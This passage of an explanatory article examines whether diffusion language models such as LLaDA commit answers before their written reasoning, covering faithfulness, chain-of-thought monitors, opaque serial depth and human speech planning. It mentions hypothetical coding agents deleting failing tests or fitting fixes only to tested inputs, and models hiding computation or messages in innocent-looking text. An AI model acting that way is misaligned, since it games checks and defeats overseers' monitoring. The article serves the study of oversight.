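# Do models that plan whole outputs at once make their reasoning less transparent?

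## How language models write, and what it means for written reasoning to be faithful

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which pieces of text fit a given context. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users and safety researchers read it to learn how the model reached its answer. These readers assume that the written reasoning came before the conclusion and helped produce it. That assumption can be wrong for some models, because they form a conclusion, or the outline of a whole text, before they write the steps that lead to it.

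In *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) gave a word problem to LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and recorded the order in which the parts of its reply appeared. In the problem, Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses. One glass costs $5, and every second glass costs only 60% of that, so the correct total is $64, with eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3. LLaDA's reply looks like ordinary working. It splits the glasses into two groups of eight, prices one group at $30 and the other at $18, adds the two and closes with "Solution: 48". But "Solution: 48" was in place by step 10 of 127, the sum of $30 and $18 by step 20, and most of the opening lines only after step 40. Those late lines calculate the price of eight $5 glasses as 6 × $5 and 60% of $5 as $3.60, whereas correct arithmetic would have contradicted the total already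 in place.

### Tokens, activations and chains of thought

Language models handle text as tokens. A token may be a short word, a piece of a longer one, a digit or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. To predict a token, the model runs the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each token in the vocabulary. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

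What a model computes during a forward pass exists only as activations, which people cannot read without special tools. Theorists use the term opaque serial depth for the longest chain of computation that passes through no state a human can read. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out in tokens before answering. Researchers first adopted it to get better answers. The fixed number of layers limits how much work one forward pass can do, but later passes can build on intermediate results that the model has written down.

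The chain of thought was only later used for oversight, and overseers often see it indirectly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish between the raw reasoning tokens, the summary that a provider may release in their place, and the explanation that an interface shows. A summary can drop the raw text's hedging and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

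### Writing from left to right

Most models write in reading order. The model takes the prompt, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and runs again on the lengthened text. The probability of a text x with L tokens is then a product with one factor for each position:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Each factor depends only on the prompt and on earlier tokens. The technical literature calls such models autoregressive.

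*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a left-to-right model, each token can affect only the text displayed after it. If the model writes its answer below its working, the answer can depend on every line of the working, but none of those lines can depend on the written answer because it does not exist yet.

That guarantee covers only tokens. By the end of the prompt, the activations may already strongly favour one answer, and the model may write working that leads to it. A left-to-right model could settle on 48 before writing its working and still produce the same reply about the glasses, and the order of its tokens would look normal.

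### Masked diffusion

LLaDA is a masked diffusion model. Such a model trains on texts in which random tokens have been replaced with blanks, called masks, and learns to predict the missing tokens from the visible ones on either side. To write, it starts with a canvas, which is a block of output positions that are all masked.

The model then repeats a denoising step, which *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes in its usual form. The model predicts a token for every masked position at once, and the probability it assigns to each prediction serves as its confidence. The sampler, the routine that runs the model, keeps the most confident predictions and masks the rest again. In the next step, the model can use the kept tokens to predict positions to their left as well as to their right. Yeom and colleagues say a token is committed at the step when the sampler keeps it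 for good.

This example uses the real procedure with invented confidences. The question is "A pen costs $2. What do 3 pens cost?", the canvas has eight positions, and the sampler keeps two tokens per step. In step 1, the model predicts all eight positions. It gives "Answer:" in position 7 a confidence of 0.97 and "6" in position 8 a confidence of 0.93, since replies to such questions often end this way and the multiplication is easy. Its best guess for position 1 is "3", with a confidence of only 0.5. The sampler keeps positions 7 and 8 and masks the other six again. Step 2 adds the equals sign and the full stop. Step 3 adds the multiplication sign and the "6" in position 5, which the model can now copy from the answer on its right. Step 4 fills in the two factors.

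| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| 1 | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | Answer: | 6 |
| 2 | □ | □ | □ | = | □ | . | Answer: | 6 |
| 3 | □ | × | □ | = | 6 | . | Answer: | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | × | 2 | = | 6 | . | Answer: | 6 |

Someone who reads the finished line will assume that the final 6 follows from the multiplication before it, but the model committed the 6 three steps before either factor. Yeom and colleagues measure this by subtracting the reasoning's median commitment time from the answer's, with time expressed as a fraction of the whole run. The six reasoning tokens committed at steps 4, 3, 4, 2, 3 and 2, so their median is step 3, or 0.75. The answer committed at step 1, or 0.25. The difference is −0.5, and any negative value makes a response answer-first. They call reasoning positions that commit after the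 answer "backfill", which here includes all six.

Step 4 also shows a weakness of writing in parallel. "3 × 2" and "2 × 3" are equally good, so the model may give each of the two open positions roughly even odds of being a 3 or a 2. Because the sampler fills both positions in the same step, it can't base either choice on the other, so the line may come out as "3 × 3 = 6". According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), writing in parallel can produce local inconsistencies and conflicting grammar. A sampler that keeps one token per step avoids the problem but is slower.

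The answer does not have to come early. The model commits to tokens as it becomes confident in them, so an answer that takes several operations to work out can stay masked while the model commits to easier tokens around it. Yu and colleagues observed this on harder arithmetic. The record of commitments shows when each visible token became final, but Yeom and colleagues caution that it does not show when the network finished a calculation. The model also computes activations for masked positions in each forward pass. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats these activations as possible intermediate reasoning steps, which other positions can use before any token appears.

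### Writing in blocks

Many diffusion models combine the two ways of writing. They fill in one block of positions in any order, treat it as fixed context, and then move to the next block on the right. Blocks of one token give ordinary left-to-right writing, while a single block covering the whole output lets the model fill in any position first.

Block size strongly affects when answers appear. Horvitz and colleagues ran LLaDA on 500 grade-school arithmetic problems with 128 output positions. Without blocks, the answer appeared at step 17 on average. With blocks of 32, it appeared at step 83, and accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. Part of the delay comes from longer replies, which averaged 112 tokens with blocks and 75 without.

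DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of masks and fills canvases of 256 tokens one after another. The entire reply about the glasses would fit in one canvas, so the model could still finalize the answer before the working. In a solution that spans several canvases, the model finalizes the early ones before it starts the one that contains the answer.

Google released DiffusionGemma in June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026). Inception followed in October with Mercury 3, which it describes in *Diffusion at Scale* as the most capable diffusion language model to date. Most leading models still write from left to right. Dieleman (2026) describes modern language models as "by and large" autoregressive in *Continuous diffusion language models*.

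### Faithfulness, post-hoc reasoning and monitorability

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) stress in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that reasoning can be easy to follow without being faithful. Li and colleagues count a single step of reasoning as faithful only if the model's activations encode the content of the step and that encoding helps to cause the output. In the glasses example, LLaDA would have to have represented the $30 and the $18 before it arrived at 48, and 48 would have to depend on them. The order of commitment makes that doubtful but doesn't rule it out, because the model may have computed both amounts in its activations during the first ten steps.

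One cause of low faithfulness is post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes to fit an answer it has already settled on. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists two others: the text may support the computation without describing it, or the model may covertly encode information in its wording. According to the same paper, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

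Post-hoc reasoning can still be good reasoning. Horvitz and colleagues took 1,000 arithmetic problems that LLaDA had failed, put the correct answer into the answer positions and let the model fill in the working. GPT-4o, used as a grader, marked 44% of the resulting solutions correct. A student could learn from those solutions, but they aren't evidence of how LLaDA reaches an answer when it isn't given one.

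Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's output can tell relevant facts about the model's behaviour. The reader, or monitor, may be a person but is often another language model looking for something specific, such as an error or an attempt to cheat. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable by a given class of monitors if a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a simple baseline does on new cases. A weak monitor can therefore miss a behaviour even when the text contains all the information needed to detect it.

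Unfaithful reasoning may still be useful to a monitor. Suppose a coding agent decides, before writing anything, to delete a failing test so that its work will pass. It then writes that the test is out of date and that it will remove it. The reasoning is unfaithful because the stated reason played no part in the choice. A monitor that checks for test tampering would still catch the deletion, because the agent wrote that it would remove the test. The glasses reply is also useful, since anyone who sees eight $5 glasses priced at $30 knows not to trust the 48, whichever number the model settled on first.

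Monitors can also fail when there is some evidence that the reasoning is faithful. Li and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-14B analyse code for security flaws, and suppressed one direction in its activations associated with the step where it identifies a flaw. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the stated step affects the answer. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models, which saw the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, gave the analyses exactly the right grade only 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. For instance, the jury accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow, although all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

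A monitor's success needs careful interpretation. In a companion study on factual questions, Li and colleagues gave models hints that appealed to an authority, and a monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the result isn't evidence that the written reasoning helped. Faithful reasoning can also mislead a monitor. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes how a model whose reasoning is slanted towards a conclusion can report that reasoning accurately and persuade a monitor that an unsafe response is safe.

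### Form, method and answer

"Planning ahead" can mean settling a text's form (its length, layout or rhyme), its answer, or its method, and these appeared at different steps in the glasses reply. LLaDA placed the marker that ends the text at step 2, before any words, which fixed where the reply would stop. The answer, 48, was there by step 10. The method was to price two groups of glasses and add the amounts. The sum appeared by step 20, but the division of 16 glasses into two groups of eight appeared only after step 40.

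An early choice of form rarely threatens transparency unless the form leaves no room to reason. If a model settles on five lines of working followed by "Solution:", the number after the colon isn't fixed yet, and the five lines can still determine it. But Horvitz and colleagues saw diffusion models commit end-of-text markers so early that the replies were short or empty. Dream, another open diffusion model, averaged 103 tokens per reply with blocks of 32 but only 24 without blocks, and its accuracy dropped from 78% to 34%. Such replies are hard to oversee because they contain so little reasoning, even if that reasoning is faithful.

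Careful solvers normally settle on a method early. If the model first chooses to price the two groups separately and then works out the prices in the text, a reader can see the method, and the result depends on the written steps. But the model may never write down why it chose that method. A coding agent might write a fix that handles only the inputs in the test suite because it expects nobody to check any others. It could describe the fix accurately, line by line, without mentioning that expectation. An overseer would then know how the code works but not why the agent limited it to those inputs, which matters more.

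Fixing the answer early does the most to make a chain of thought uninformative, because the answer then no longer depends on the reasoning. Once the total is fixed at 48, the model can't correct it in later lines and has to match those lines to it. Only leaning towards an answer is less serious, since a left-to-right model may favour one answer at first and drop it when the working points to another.

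How much a reader loses also depends on the problem. A model can probably work out the price of three pens in one forward pass, and then it has little need for the written steps. When a model cannot solve a problem without intermediate steps, according to *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, its chain of thought is more likely to be a necessary part of the computation and so safer to trust. The dangerous cases are those where a model can answer without the written steps and relies on something an overseer would want to know about, such as a hint in the prompt, but gives other reasons in writing.

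## Theory: what the finished text can and cannot show about the order of reasoning

Researchers know the order in which LLaDA wrote its reply about the glasses only because they recorded every denoising step. The bad arithmetic might have made a reader of the finished reply suspicious, but a model that chooses its answer first can also write flawless working. In general, because of a basic rule of probability, readers cannot determine the order from finished texts, however many they collect.

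### Two orders, one distribution of texts

Call the question q, the reasoning r and the answer a. The probability that a model responds to q with a particular r and a splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

Reasoning first: p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

Answer first: p(r, a | q) = p(a | q) · p(r | q, a)

A model can choose its reasoning first and then an answer to suit it, or its answer first and then reasoning to suit that. In either case, the probability of the whole text is the probability of the part chosen first multiplied by the probability of the other part given the first. Both products equal the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer, so a reasoning-first model and an answer-first model can produce the same texts with the same frequencies.

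Here is a case with invented numbers. The question is whether 91 is a prime number, and the model knows only two pieces of reasoning. In r₁ it tries to divide 91 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and finds that 7 × 13 = 91. In r₂ it gives up after 5. The answer a₁ is "not prime" and a₂ is "prime". A reasoning-first model writes r₁ with probability 0.6 and r₂ with probability 0.4. It answers "not prime" with probability 0.9 after r₁ and 0.2 after r₂, so it sometimes slips, and sometimes gets the right answer despite poor working. Then:

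p(a₁) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

p(r₁ | a₁) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87

Similarly, p(r₁ | a₂) = 0.06 / 0.38 ≈ 0.16. An answer-first model needs only these numbers. It picks "not prime" with probability 0.62, then writes r₁ with probability 0.87 if it picked "not prime" and 0.16 if it picked "prime".

| Reply | Reasoning-first model | Answer-first model | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
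| r₁, "not prime" | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.62 × 0.871 | 0.54 |
| r₁, "prime" | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.38 × 0.158 | 0.06 |
| r₂, "not prime" | 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.62 × 0.129 | 0.08 |
| r₂, "prime" | 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.38 × 0.842 | 0.32 |

Someone who read a million replies from each model would find the same four texts in the same proportions.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove this for texts of any length and any fixed order of writing. Each factor is a ratio of two joint probabilities, and when the factors are multiplied together, everything cancels except the probability of the whole text. For three tokens written in the order 3, 1, 2:

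p(x₃) · [p(x₁, x₃) / p(x₃)] · [p(x₁, x₂, x₃) / p(x₁, x₃)] = p(x₁, x₂, x₃)

Masked diffusion training does not favour an order either. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) shows, for two tokens, that the masked diffusion objective is the same as that of a method that averages over both orders. A masked diffusion model therefore learns to predict reasoning from answers as well as answers from reasoning. Which it does in a given reply depends on the sampler and on where the model is confident.

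Trained models only approximate the true probabilities, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that some orders are harder to model than others. To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues trained 27 copies of GPT-2, an early left-to-right model, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, with the text forwards, backwards or in a fixed scrambled order. The forward and backward models' scores for individual texts had a correlation above 0.99, but the forward models consistently did slightly better, and the gap grew with model size. The scrambled models did much worse. An answer-first model might leave similar statistical traces, but finding them would take many replies and an equally good reasoning-first model for comparison. The experiment also reversed or scrambled individual tokens, so it doesn't show how large the traces would be when only the answer and the reasoning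 are swapped.

### What happens when someone changes the reasoning

The two models differ in whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and an experimenter can test that directly. Among replies that contain r₁, both models answer "not prime" 90% of the time. If the experimenter replaces r₁ with r₂ and lets each model finish, the chance of "not prime" drops to 20% for the reasoning-first model, because its answer depends on r₂. The chance stays at 90% for the answer-first model, which had already chosen its answer.

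Real results can fall in between. If the chance dropped to 55%, the model might have chosen its answer beforehand in half of its runs and derived it from the text in the other half. It might also have favoured an answer beforehand in every run, with the text partly changing that preference, which would give the same average. A left-to-right model can produce any of these results too, since its activations may favour an answer before it writes the reasoning.

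Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, build the distinction into their definition of faithful reasoning, which has three parts:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing that helps to predict the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

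Sufficiency and completeness are properties of the distribution of texts, so they cannot distinguish the two models in the prime-number example. For either model, reading the reasoning reduces an observer's uncertainty about the answer from 0.96 bits to an average of 0.57 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Necessity, by contrast, "cannot be read off transcripts alone", according to Jia and colleagues, because testing it requires altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

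The result also depends on how the reasoning is altered. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a misleading hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54%. Blocking a model's access to its own reasoning should disturb the answers of the more faithful model more, but it disturbed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. Measuring how sensitive the answers were to small changes in the reasoning ranked the models as expected. A surprising result from a single intervention is therefore weak evidence about which model relies on its reasoning.

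The other way to establish the order of reasoning is to record the process. For a diffusion model, this record can be the log of denoising steps. For a left-to-right model, researchers have to look at activations instead.

### Why hard problems constrain the order

The equality of the two products says nothing about how hard each factor is to compute. An answer-first model needs p(a | q), the probability of each answer before any reasoning exists. In terms of the reasoning-first model, that is a sum over everything it might have written:

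p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

This sum has two terms in the prime-number example. For a long proof or a large program it has an enormous number, and an answer-first model must compute or approximate the total without writing anything down. It cannot do this in one forward pass if the problem is hard enough.

Svete and Sabharwal (2025) prove a version of this for masked diffusion in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They consider a model that predicts every masked token perfectly, whatever else is visible, and a sampler that fills positions in random order. The sampler will sometimes fill the answer's position before any of the reasoning, and the model can only get the probabilities right in that case if one forward pass is enough to solve the problem. Such a model therefore cannot compute anything outside AC⁰, the class of functions that fixed-depth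 circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. These circuits can't even determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

A model that fills in its most confident positions first avoids this limit because it can leave a hard answer until later, as Yu and colleagues saw on harder arithmetic. A model can still commit to a wrong answer early. The theory only implies that a model that reliably solves problems too hard for one pass must do some of the work in the passes before it commits to an answer.

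### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a way to calculate a limit on how much work a model can do between two readable states. It treats the model as a circuit, a network of simple operations that each take one or two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Operations that don't depend on each other can run side by side, so depth counts only the steps that have to wait for earlier ones. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the numbers can be added in four pairs, then the four sums in two pairs, then the last two sums together.

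The same function can have many circuits, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define its depth as that of the shallowest one. They exclude circuits whose size grows faster than a polynomial in the model's number of parameters, because otherwise a huge table listing the output for every possible input would make any computation look shallow. They then mark the points in the circuit that a person can read, such as the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth needed to compute any readable point from the readable points before it.

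For a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, it grows as

O(L · (log T + log D))

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text and D the number of activations per position. The logarithms come from sums like the one above. Each layer adds up values across activations and across tokens, and a sum of n values has a depth of about log₂ n. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 4370 + 8 · log₂ T, which comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8. The largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, has a bound of 11,662.

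A chain of thought lets the model go beyond this depth, but in a standard transformer, information from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a token. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows, some intermediate result has to appear in the text. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that models rely on their chains of thought to solve hard problems.

The argument also applies to diffusion models that carry only tokens from one step to the next. An answer that such a model commits at step k can depend on at most k forward passes, linked by the tokens visible at each step. In the pen example, the model committed its "6" at step 1, so it computed that answer in a single pass, as a left-to-right model does when it answers immediately.

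This limit does not guarantee transparency, for several reasons. The calculated depths are upper bounds on what a design could do, and nobody knows how many steps an ordinary question needs. Complexity theory offers abstract examples, such as the general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes, which circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve under widely believed conjectures. But a few thousand elementary steps are enough for many everyday questions, and the model can compute the answers to those without writing anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that transformers can in principle hide a computation inside innocent-looking text, so the intermediate result would be in the text without any reader noticing it.

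A model's reasoning can also be obscure even when its intermediate states are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a diffusion model whose canvas first reads "The answer is 8" and at the next step "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the answer changed, but not why. A left-to-right model's chain of thought often includes the reason for such a change, because it tends to imitate people's written reasoning. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, use "variable transparency" for understanding the states and "algorithmic transparency" for understanding the process that links them. Opaque serial depth concerns only variable transparency.

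### Which states count as readable

The calculation's result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone, or considering what the state was rewarded for in training. States trained to imitate human writing should be readable, while states trained only to help produce correct answers may not be.

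Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has proposed a fixed standard. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a state as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned to produce it in pre-training, by imitating media that people can understand. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
- Developers have not since enlarged the set of possible outputs, for example with new symbols that have no human meaning or with vectors in place of tokens.
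- Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its activations.

They add, for clarity, that training must not send error signals backwards through the state as if it were a continuous quantity. Such signals could adjust the state in ways that match no human meaning. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. For a standard transformer it is roughly

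L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the number of activations per position, S is the length of the text and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 activations per position and a text of 131,072 tokens comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000.

Their classification of designs turns on what passes from one step to the next.

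| Design | What passes between steps | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right model with a written chain of thought | Tokens | One forward pass |
| Token-only diffusion, such as LLaDA and Dream | Tokens and masks | One forward pass |
| Diffusion with added vectors, such as DiffusionGemma | Tokens and vectors | High; rises with the number of denoising steps |
| Continuous diffusion, such as Plaid | Noisy versions of the vectors that represent tokens | High; rises with the number of denoising steps |
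| Looped transformer, which runs all its layers k times per token | Activations | k forward passes |
| Continuous thought, such as Meta's COCONUT | The last layer's activations | One forward pass for every reasoning step |

If the 60-layer model above reasoned for 1,000 steps the way COCONUT does, its NLS depth would rise from 4,920 to 4.92 million. Looped transformers are harder to classify because two loops through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, but developers could add many more loops. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may use a looped design.

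Some models pass on a weighted average of the vectors for several likely tokens instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these mixtures readable because they still consist of tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues disagree because the model never encountered such averages in pre-training. DiffusionGemma passes similar mixtures between denoising steps. Engels and colleagues calculate that its depth is either 1.1 or 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the corresponding left-to-right model, depending on whether the mixtures count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for reading internal states can fully replace a written chain of thought.

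NLS depth is useful for oversight because a developer can work it out before training a model. But it doesn't depend on what the text ends up looking like. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, its NLS depth would not change. Token-only diffusion gets a low score for a similar reason, even though Sheffield and colleagues suspect that its reasoning will be much harder to follow than a left-to-right chain of thought. The model works on the whole canvas at once, and its intermediate states are likely to look garbled. They considered a stricter rule under which a state counts as readable only if the model writes a small amount of text per pass, such as a sentence rather than 10,000 tokens. They left this rule out of their main definition because they don't currently expect it to make much difference.

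### What masked diffusion can compute

Svete and Sabharwal compare masked diffusion with other designs by asking which problems each can solve, given suitable weights and enough steps. Their idealised diffusion model selects which positions to fill and can also overwrite positions it has already filled. They prove that this model and a chain of thought can each simulate the other. The diffusion model simulates a chain of thought by filling in one token at a time, although in their construction it needs a much larger canvas. A chain of thought simulates diffusion by writing out the entire canvas again after every denoising step.

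Diffusion is faster when a problem splits into parts. Suppose a text describes 64 shuffles of five cups, and the question is where the ball ends up. A chain of thought can note the ball's position after each shuffle, which takes 64 steps. A diffusion model can combine neighbouring shuffles in parallel, turning 64 into 32, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes six rounds. Svete and Sabharwal prove that masked diffusion can solve every problem of this type in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. A chain of thought with equally few steps cannot, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits. Other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, don't seem to split this way. For those, writing in parallel gives no such speedup, and an ordinary chain of thought is more efficient.

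Their closest match is between masked diffusion and looped transformers with blank positions as working space. Given the same number of steps, and allowing for a modest difference in space, the two can solve exactly the same problems. This is consistent with Redwood's classification, which gives token-only diffusion the depth of one pass and looped transformers the depth of k passes, because the theorem is about which answers a model can reach, while NLS depth is about what a person could read along the way. A looped transformer carries its intermediate results in activations, whereas a diffusion model has to put them on the canvas.

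Intermediate results on the canvas are not necessarily legible. To imitate a looped transformer, the diffusion model in the proof needs extra positions in proportion to the number of activations, because tokens carry much less information than activations. It can store the looped transformer's internal state in those extra tokens, which need not form words that mean anything to a reader. A model that developers had trained to use tokens this way would fail Redwood's condition against treating them as another kind of data. The idealised model can also overwrite its canvas, so its finished text may contain none of the intermediate results.

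The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Svete and Sabharwal expect training to push towards more understandable steps in masked diffusion models than in looped transformers. A masked diffusion model is trained to fill in blanks in human text, so it learns subtasks that people can recognise. The training signal for a looped transformer comes only from its final output, so it has to develop its own intermediate steps.

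## Experiments on people: how much speakers plan before they speak

A finished sentence doesn't show when its speaker chose each word, just as a model's finished reply doesn't show the order in which the model decided its contents. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s by collecting slips of the tongue, timing how long people hesitate before speaking and recording where they look. People also plan ahead, but listeners don't normally conclude from this that a speaker's reasons are false.

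### Message, grammar and sound

Most theories of speech production divide it into levels that Merrill Garrett proposed in 1975 and Willem Levelt developed in 1989. Wheeldon and Konopka review these theories and the evidence for them in *Grammatical Encoding for Speech Production* (2023). The speaker first forms a message, which holds the content of the utterance, such as who did what to whom, but not its words or their order. In grammatical encoding, the speaker selects words, gives them roles such as subject and object, and builds a structure that puts them in order. The speaker then retrieves the sounds of the words and prepares to pronounce them.

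These levels can work on different parts of a sentence at the same time. A speaker can pronounce "The politician" while choosing a verb and still deciding how the sentence will end. Planning scope, which is how much a speaker has prepared when they start talking, can therefore be large for the message and small for the sounds.

Garrett inferred the levels largely from exchange errors, in which two pieces of a sentence trade places. Exchanged words, as in "I put the oven in the cake", usually belong to the same part of speech and often come from different phrases. Exchanged sounds, as in "a cot hup of tea", mostly come from neighbouring words, whatever their part of speech. The speaker must have had both "oven" and "cake" available early to swap them, so grammatical encoding seems to span roughly a clause, while the planning of sounds seems to cover only a few words.

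Exchange errors are weak evidence about normal planning because they are rare and show only what was available when something went wrong. They also reveal little about the message, since the speaker in both examples knew what they meant.

### Phrases and words

Smith and Wheeldon (1999) measured fluent speech instead. According to Wheeldon and Konopka, participants saw three pictured objects in a row, some of which moved, and described the scene from left to right as quickly and fluently as they could. Depending on how the objects moved, the right description was like "The dog and the foot move above the kite" or "The dog moves above the foot and the kite". Both sentences name the same objects in one clause, but the first sentence begins with a longer phrase.

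Speakers took 77 milliseconds longer to start when the first phrase was the long one. If they had planned the whole clause, or only the first word, the two kinds of sentence should have started equally fast. The delay suggests that they prepared the first phrase before speaking. Later researchers found no such delay when people simply listed the pictures' names, so the way the objects were grouped on the screen did not cause it.

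In another of Smith and Wheeldon's experiments, speakers took 142 milliseconds longer to start sentences with two clauses than sentences with one. Besides preparing the first phrase, they had apparently done some work on the second clause before speaking, though the delay doesn't show whether they had chosen its words.

The evidence is mixed on whether speakers retrieve all the words of even the first phrase before they speak. Allum and Wheeldon (2009) showed participants one of the pictured objects for a second before the full scene appeared. Seeing the second-named object early helped people start saying "The dog and the fork are blue", but not "The fork above the dog is blue", where that object lies outside the first small phrase. This fits the idea that speakers retrieve the words of one phrase before they start.

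Zhao and Yang (2016), in *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental*, suspected that the preview might only have helped people to recognise the object, not to find the word for it. Their own test used the fact that people name pictures more slowly when all the pictures in a series belong to one category, such as animals. Many researchers attribute this to difficulty in choosing between related words. Chinese speakers produced sentences like "The chair and the boat are both red". Speech started later and the speakers' brain potentials changed when the first nouns all came from one category, but not when the second nouns did. The participants repeatedly used the same few pictures and the same sentence structure, which should have made it easy to plan further ahead, so the lack of an effect for the second nouns is fairly strong evidence that they chose nouns one at a time.

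The two sets of results are compatible if speakers plan a phrase's structure before they retrieve all of its words. A speaker can start saying "The chair and the boat" knowing that a second object will follow, but not yet having retrieved the word "boat".

### The gist of an event

Eye movements give a more detailed record, because people tend to look at whatever they are about to describe. Griffin and Bock (2000), in *What the eyes say about speaking*, tracked the gaze of people who described simple events. Speakers looked at things in the order they mentioned them, and started looking at each one less than a second before naming it. This fits the idea that speakers choose words one at a time. But their first glances resembled those of people who only had to understand the event. Griffin and Bock concluded that speakers quickly grasped what was happening and chose the subject of the sentence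 on that basis.

*Minding the clock* (2003), a study of people telling the time from clocks, found a similar division. Speakers could connect what they saw with what they would say within 300 milliseconds, and then put the phrases together slowly, piece by piece. In Mack, Nerantzini and Thompson's *Recovery of Sentence Production Processes Following Language Treatment in Aphasia* (2017), a comparison group of ten older adults without language problems looked equally at the person acting and the person acted upon during the first 400 milliseconds. Mack and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the speakers were building an abstract frame for the sentence before filling in words.

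*Scope of Message Planning* (Konopka, 2025) examines how much detail the early message contains. It analyses the speech and gaze of 51 English speakers who described pictures such as a tailor cutting a dress. Some pictures contained a second dress, so speakers had to specify which one they meant, using a short description ("the long dress") or a longer one ("the dress with sleeves"), depending on the picture. Because the dress comes last in the sentence, speakers could ignore it until they had mentioned the tailor and the cutting.

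Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, well before they spoke, speakers looked less at the tailor when there were two dresses. That could just mean that a busier picture attracts attention, but their gaze also depended on the length of the phrase they would later use for the dress. When a short description was enough, they looked less at the tailor before using a longer phrase. When they needed a long description, they looked more at the tailor before using a longer phrase, as if they had noticed the difficulty and put it off. Konopka concludes that the early message includes the characters at both ends of the sentence but not the fine detail. A speaker might know from the start that the dress will need some description, and work out which description later.

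### When speakers choose the verb

Researchers can test the idea of an early frame by studying when speakers choose verbs. A verb determines much of a sentence's structure, so many theories predict that speakers choose it early, even when it comes last. In *The Timing of Verb Selection in Japanese Sentence Production*, Momma, Slevc and Phillips (2015) tested this in Japanese, which puts the verb at the end of the sentence.

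In one study, 24 students saw pictures of actions, each with a written verb on top that they had to ignore. A verb with a related meaning makes it harder to choose the right one. When the students only had to name the action, related verbs slowed them by about 30 milliseconds. In the main experiment, they produced short sentences that started with either the object, such as the Japanese for "cat pet", meaning that someone pets the cat, or the subject, as in "dog howls". If a related verb delays the start of the sentence, the speaker must have been choosing the verb before saying the noun.

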